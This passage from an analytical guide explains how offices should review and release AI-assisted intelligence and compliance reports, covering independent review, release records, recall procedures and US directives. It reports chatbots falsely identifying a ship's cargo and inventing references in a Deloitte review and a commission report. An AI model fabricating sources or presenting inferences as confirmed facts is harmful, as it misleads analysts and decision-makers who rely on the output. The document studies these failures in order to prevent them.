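errors remain. But if the second reviewer has the same blind spots, both catch the same 7 and the second review achieves nothing. Most real pairs will fall somewhere between. For example, a second reviewer who catches only 30% of what the first one missed leaves 2.1 errors.

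Two engineers from the same office may both catch a wrong reactor type and both miss a wrong legal verb. A lawyer who catches fewer errors than either engineer might still be the better second reviewer if those errors include the ones the first engineer missed. A safeguards engineer and a treaty lawyer might therefore be a useful pair for reviewing a compliance assessment.

The second reviewer should work from a clean copy. The first reviewer's marks are likely to act like the boxes in the Sandia experiments and draw attention away from unmarked passages. Working separately also lets the office estimate how many errors the draft contained. If the first reviewer finds $n_1$ errors, the second finds $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists, the estimate is

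$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}$$

Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. If each reviewer finds 7 errors and 5 are on both lists, the estimated total is 7 × 7 / 5, or about 10. Together they have found 9, so about one is probably left. The method assumes that the reviewers are independent and that all the errors are equally easy to find. When reviewers share blind spots, the estimate is too low. If a draft has 10 errors and both reviewers find the same 7, the estimate is 7 × 7 / 7, or 7, and the draft appears to have no errors left when 3 remain. The office can detect this problem by planting a known number of errors in the draft.

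### Whether a human in the loop gives false comfort

Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, argues that military AI remains dangerous even when a person makes the final decision. He writes that people who support a "human in the loop" presumably imagine someone like Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly disbelieved a computer's warning of an American missile launch. Keating's counterexamples include a false AI-assisted intelligence report on a Chinese ship, and reporting by *+972 Magazine* that Israeli personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for a targeting system that made errors as much as 10% of the time.

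Jacquelyn Schneider, a former US Air Force intelligence officer who now directs a wargaming programme at Stanford University, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question their data. In her view, AI makes it easier to be confident in an assessment while knowing less about where the data came from.

A review can even make a report worse. Suppose a draft has 10 errors and an analyst who expects no further review catches 5. If the same analyst leaves the checking to a reviewer who is short of time and catches only 3, 7 errors remain instead of 5. Everyone involved will also believe the report is more reliable because two people have seen it.

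Defenders of human review can reply that results depend on working conditions, above all on the reviewer's time, independence and authority to stop the report. Military targeting allows very little time, while a reviewer of a nonproliferation report may have days. This fairly answers the claim that human review is always a formality. But much of the objection remains valid, because an office that doesn't provide those conditions can't count on the benefits of review.

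The Sandia letter task suggests that reviewers need more than time and authority to catch a machine's errors. Each image stayed on the screen until the participant answered, and the participant's answer was final whatever the box indicated, yet participants missed many of the machine's omissions. The instructions asked for quick answers, the participants had little motivation, and they saw the machine's answer before they could form their own. Offices probably neglect independence more than any other condition, since it is natural to hand the reviewer a finished draft and ask for comments.

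A reviewer who finds a possible error also needs the authority to act on it. A junior analyst who doubts a figure an hour before a ministerial briefing may mention it but give way when a senior colleague wants to proceed. The doubt will have no effect unless the office's rules allow the analyst to hold the report until someone has checked the source.

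## Approving a report for release

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, a report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. American forces prepared to board the ship. Just before the operation, officials looked into the report's origin and found that an analyst had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident for CNN that September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

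### Where someone could have stopped it

The analyst, who worked for a special operations command, began by asking a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the list of its cargo. Asking a model to find or translate entries would have been reasonable, because a person can check each one against the document. Deciding whether goods belong to a weapons programme is a task for an expert, because a mistake could start a fight between two nuclear powers.

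According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), the chatbot combined open-source information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other signals) before reaching its conclusion. Models are especially error-prone when they combine sources, so the sentence stating that conclusion was the first one to trace. An analyst who looked separately for a source listing the item and a source linking it to a weapons programme would probably have found that at least one was missing.

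The analyst accepted the chatbot's answer. An engineer or customs specialist who had not seen that answer could have judged what the goods were from the manifest and other documents that identify cargo.

Then the analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report. Schuler writes that the familiar format apparently made the flawed analysis look like a conventional product. A label on the cargo claim, such as "inferred by a chatbot, not confirmed", could have prevented this if it had stayed with the claim through every edit.

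The report then went out. An approver could have stopped it by asking to see the manifest entry behind the main claim, which might have taken a few minutes. It is not publicly known whether anyone besides the analyst reviewed the report before release.

Commanders treated the report as accurate, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. They could have asked for a second, independent source before launching aircraft. When officials finally examined the report, they halted the operation, and the ship sailed on.

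### What the account rests on

Every published version of the story goes back to CNN, so together they count as one source. CNN's support also varies from claim to claim, as the passages in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) show:

| Claim | Who told CNN |
|---|---|
| The military planned to intercept the ship. | Four unnamed people |
| Armed personnel were preparing to board. | Two of them |
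| Military aircraft were in the air. | One of those two and one other person |
| The report was "entirely false" and "almost started a war". | One person |

Some of these details changed as other outlets retold the story. The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information* attributes the claim about aircraft to "the two other sources", which would mean that different sources described the aircraft and the boarding party. It also reports that a special operations analyst discovered the use of AI, whereas in CNN's account the analyst wrote the report and officials discovered the problem. An office that used the retelling as a case study would credit the wrong person with catching the error.

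CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. It also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government tool, according to Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026). If it was a public chatbot, giving it classified material would also have been a security breach.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot invented an item or misread a real one. Anyone who opened the manifest could have caught an invented item, but a reviewer would have needed to know about pumps to notice if the chatbot had mistaken an ordinary industrial pump for weapons equipment.

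The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond to AFP, the news agency whose story The Straits Times published as *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Days later, three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked the Defense Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence to let inspectors general investigate. Their letter, described in IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026), also asks about a strike in Minab, Iran, for which an AI targeting platform reportedly used outdated geographical data. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, may have access to classified details, but the letter cites only public reports and calls the ship case a "potential" hallucination,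 so it doesn't independently confirm CNN's account. The Pentagon does not appear to have replied publicly since.

The outline of the story is credible because four people described the same episode and officials have not denied it. It is a useful example of how a false claim can get past several people. CNN's sources also mentioned similar errors elsewhere in the intelligence community, but there is no count of those errors or of the AI-assisted reports that were correct, so nobody can work out how often this happens.

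### Invented references under a trusted name

A respected author can reassure readers just as a familiar format can. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a review it had commissioned from the consulting firm Deloitte for about A$440,000. The review examined the computer system that helps the government penalise jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a University of Sydney researcher in health and welfare law, noticed that the review cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court judgment. One reference credited a law professor he knew of with a book outside her field.

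In October the department published a corrected version that left out the invented material and disclosed that the team had used a tool based on GPT-4o. Deloitte agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but it doesn't explain what the original claims were based on. Rudge pointed out that the new version sometimes replaced one invented reference with several real ones, which suggested to him that the claim had never come from a particular source.

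In May 2025 the news site NOTUS found that a presidential commission's report on children's health cited seven studies that did not exist. A White House spokeswoman blamed "formatting issues" and did not confirm that anyone had used AI.

Anyone who searched for the titles would have seen that something was wrong, yet both reports came out under names that suggested someone had already checked them. Outsiders were able to catch the mistakes because the reports were published. A classified assessment or a confidential report to a ministry has far fewer readers, and most of them can't open its sources, so the office that releases it has to do the kind of checking that Rudge did.

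### What a release record should hold

A release record is a file that stays with the report and documents how it was made and checked. The example below uses the earlier draft about a refurbished laboratory at a research reactor:

| Entry | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The product name, version number, date of use and search settings | If that version turns out to have a fault, the office can find every report it affected. |
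| Prompts | The full instructions, including later requests such as "make this shorter" | A reviewer can see whether a question assumed its answer. |
| Sources | A saved copy of the conference paper, with page 4 marked | The reviewer sees what the analyst saw, even if the web page changes. |
| Passages the model wrote | Paragraphs 3 to 6, with the model's original output attached | The reviewer knows where invented details are most likely. |
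| Checks | "Work took place in 2023: compared with page 4 by A. Silva, 9 November" | The approver can ask a named person about a particular claim. |
| Unresolved doubts | "No public document shows whether the state declared the work." | The approver can decide whether the main text needs the same warning. |
| Approval | The approver's name, the time and the exact file approved | Nobody can change the text afterwards and keep the approval. |

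The prompts matter because a question's wording can steer the answer. Unlike "What does this manifest list?", the question "Which weapons components is this ship carrying?" presupposes that the ship is carrying some. Nobody has published the wording of the analyst's question about the Chinese ship.

Offices should keep the model's output as well as the prompt, because running the same prompt again may produce a different answer. Many sentences in an edited report will be partly the model's and partly the expert's. Software can compare the saved output with the final text and mark the model's wording that remains, which is more reliable than asking an analyst to remember.

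Readers need a label that helps them judge the report, but they don't need the whole record. "Prepared with the help of AI" is too vague, because it could mean that a model corrected a comma or that it invented a cargo. A better label gives the task, the affected claim and the check, for example: "A model translated the Portuguese source. A Portuguese speaker checked the two passages quoted." When a model has only corrected the spelling, an entry in the record is enough, because readers will soon ignore a warning that appears at the top of every report.

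Keeping a record takes time. Software can automatically save the model's version, the prompts, the output and the retrieved documents, but the people involved have to write down the checks and doubts. The automatic entries are enough for an internal reading list, while a report that could lead to an accusation, an inspection or the use of force needs all seven entries. The record needs the same protection as the report because the prompts may reveal what an office knows or suspects.

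### Signing off

An approver can't repeat every check, but can test whether they took place. Suppose a report has 25 claims on which its conclusion depends, and the record lists all of them as checked, although the checker never opened the source for five. If the approver picks five of the 25 at random and asks to see the source for each, the chance of picking at least one unchecked claim is

$$1-\frac{20\cdot19\cdot18\cdot17\cdot16}{25\cdot24\cdot23\cdot22\cdot21}\approx 0.71$$

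With two picks, the chance is only 37%. The random picks test the record as a whole, so the approver should always also check the claim most likely to make someone act. For the Chinese ship, that was the claim identifying the cargo.

The approver should not be the author or the person who did the checks, because both have already decided that the report is right. A small institute may have to ask a colleague from another team or a trusted outsider. Before signing, the approver compares the main judgement with the sentence the expert wrote before drafting began. The approver also confirms that any recorded doubts affecting the judgement appear in the main text, because a reader who sees a confident conclusion in the first paragraph may never reach a warning in an annex.

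Approval should also depend on what readers will do with the report. An unconfirmed claim about a shipment may justify asking a customs office for the invoice, but not boarding a ship. The approver can write that limit on the first page, in a note such as "For follow-up enquiries only. Nobody has confirmed the cargo." This also allows an office to send urgent information, such as what the manifest lists, straight away and hold back the inference about a weapons programme until a specialist has looked at it.

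### Recalling a report

If someone finds a serious error after release, the office has to reach everyone who may act on the report, including people it never sent it to. The most urgent steps come first:

1. Phone anyone who may be about to act and tell them which claim is wrong.
2. Send a recall notice to everyone who received the report. It should give the report's number and version, name the false claim and state whether the rest still holds. Ask recipients to confirm that they have read it and to forward it to anyone they gave the report to.
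3. Mark the stored copy as withdrawn and attach the notice to it. Keep the file, because investigators will need it.
4. Find later reports that cite the withdrawn one or repeat its claim, and correct them too.
5. Take the report out of any document collection that a model searches.
6. Use the release records to find other reports with the same model version, prompt or checker, and check those for the same fault.
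7. Issue a corrected report under a new number, with a short explanation of the change.

Offices may easily forget to remove a withdrawn report from the document collections that models search. A model can then retrieve the report months later and cite its false claim with a correct page number. An expert who traces the citation will find a real document that supports the claim.

The stored copy needs the notice attached because readers can miss a separate warning. In May 2002 the US Defense Intelligence Agency warned that an Iraqi defector who had described mobile biological weapons facilities was a fabricator. A presidential commission found in 2005 that his information had still reached the national intelligence estimate of October 2002 and Secretary of State Colin Powell's speech to the UN Security Council in February 2003. This happened without chatbots, but readers can miss a warning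 about any false claim that has already spread.

The correction notice must not replace one unsupported claim with another. An office that learns a chatbot guessed a ship's cargo can write that the cargo is unidentified, but not that the ship is harmless. If the office sent the report to another government or publicly accused one in it, that government needs the correction too.

Replacing a file on a website, as the Australian department did with Deloitte's review, helps new readers but doesn't reach people who downloaded the old version. A public report should therefore have a version number and a list of corrections on its first page.

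### What existing rules cover

US intelligence agencies rewrote their detailed rules for analysis after their failures over Iraq. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely and based on all available sources. It also sets nine standards for "tradecraft", the methods of good analysis. Among other things, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain uncertainties, consider alternatives and separate the underlying information from their assumptions and judgements.

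Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources in enough detail for readers to identify them, and to describe factors that affect the sources' reliability.

The report on the Chinese ship, as CNN's sources described it, would have failed the requirement to separate information from judgement. But it could have looked acceptable under the sourcing rules if it had cited the manifest and an intercepted message, both real, because a list of sources would not show that the chatbot had made the inference connecting them. Both directives took their main form years before the first chatbots of this kind, so an office has to add its own rule that analysts label any inference a model has made. It is also unclear whether the directives applied to this report, because they cover intelligence agencies' analytic products and the analyst worked for a military command.

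Other American guidance deals with AI directly. The intelligence community's 2020 AI ethics framework asks agencies to document a system's versions, limits and human oversight, which helps them manage their tools but doesn't create a record for each report. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued National Security Memorandum 25 on AI, with a framework that prohibited agencies from distributing intelligence analysis based solely on AI output without warning readers of this.

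The current administration has revoked the memorandum, which the senators criticise in their letter. IANS does not date the revocation, so it is unclear whether the framework still applied when the report on the ship circulated. Even if it did, the word "solely" might have exempted the report, because an analyst had asked the question and prepared the answer for release.

It is an open question whether a model's output can meet Directive 203. Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards* describes the problem on behalf of the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing. The staff consider fast summaries too useful to ignore, and ask how to verify that the summaries are objective, politically independent and traceable. The paper does not yet propose a method or report results.

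Traceability is the easiest of these to test, because experts can count how many claims the cited pages support. To test political independence, an office could give a model the same evidence several times, change only the reader's stated preferred answer, and see whether the model's judgement changes. Swapping country names would test one part of objectivity. None of these tests would show whether a judgement about a hidden weapons programme is correct, although Directive 203 also calls for accuracy.

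People have trouble applying the directive consistently too. In *Better Together* (2019), Marcoci and colleagues had 15 raters score 64 reports on hypothetical intelligence problems, using a rubric based on Directive 203. Individual raters agreed poorly, even after training, but averages across groups were much more reliable, and the team recommended using at least three raters. A single approver who ticks off the nine standards is therefore a weak check, and a single model given the same list might be too.

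Nuclear organisations are also writing rules for using AI. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees safety at US nuclear weapons facilities, issued a directive on 29 December 2025 on how it may start using generative AI "without undue risks", according to ExchangeMonitor's *DNFSB enters brave new world of generative AI for safety* (2026). ExchangeMonitor says the aim is to enhance "nuclear safeguards", but the board's job is to protect workers and the public from accidents. An AI summary of the article could easily misdescribe the directive as a safeguards policy. For nonproliferation offices, the directive is mainly an example of an agency setting rules for a tool before its staff begin to rely on it.

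The IAEA's 2025 workshop summary and 2026 priorities, described earlier, do not specify a record to keep for each document. An office could add a line to its release record in which the expert confirms that no model proposed the conclusion. This would combine the workshop's limit on safeguards conclusions with the American sourcing rules.

### Speed and a common standard

American officials argue that using AI in intelligence work speeds up decisions on the battlefield, and that the United States must not fall behind an adversary such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth released a strategy to accelerate the military's use of AI, promising to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". The aim, according to a memo announcing the strategy, is to give three million civilian and military staff direct access to leading models at every level of classification.

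Schuler notes a CNN report that different parts of the military and the intelligence community use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. The Pentagon's principles require AI to be traceable, reliable and governable, but they don't specify which documents an analyst should open. Few people have been available to turn the principles into procedures. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026.

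Whether a check is worth the delay depends on the situation. Let $p$ be the chance that an unchecked report contains a serious error, $r$ the share of such errors that the check would catch, $L$ the harm if readers act on the error, and $D$ the cost of waiting. The check is worthwhile when

$$p\,r\,L > D$$

If 2% of reports contain a serious error and the check catches 70% of those, waiting for the check is worthwhile whenever the harm from an error would be more than about 71 times the harm from the delay. When a missile is incoming, a delay of minutes could lead to deaths, so a long check is out of the question. A cargo ship moving at 15 knots, or about 28 kilometres an hour, would travel 56 kilometres during a two-hour check, but aircraft could still find it. People usually have days or weeks before they act on a compliance assessment, so the need for speed is a much weaker argument against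 checking it.

Supporters of rapid adoption could reply that people caught the error before anyone boarded the ship, and that intelligence about cargo was sometimes wrong long before AI. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, of carrying chemicals for weapons to Iran. After a standoff of several weeks, inspectors searched the ship in Saudi Arabia and found none. A fair comparison would need error rates for reports written with and without AI, and nobody has published them for this kind of work.

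But these points don't justify releasing reports without checks. In 2026 the error was discovered when aircraft were reportedly already in the air, and only because someone decided to look again. AI also lets analysts produce many more reports in the same time, and CNN's sources warned that pressure for speed could lead them to accept a chatbot's conclusions without enough verification. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), published in the Chinese state-run *Global Times*, quotes analysts who make a similar argument. One of them, Tian Feng, formerly of a research institute at the AI company SenseTime, recommends the traditional practice of comparing several sources. The newspaper has an obvious interest in criticising the US military, but American intelligence rules call for much the same practice.

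Units have good reason to check different things, since a translator and a targeting officer make different mistakes, so a common standard can be short. Every report would state whether its conclusion depends on anything a model identified, inferred or wrote, and name the person who compared each of those claims with its source. Units could add stricter checks for their own work. A commander who received a report from an unfamiliar office could then see within a minute whether anyone had checked the model's claims against their sources.
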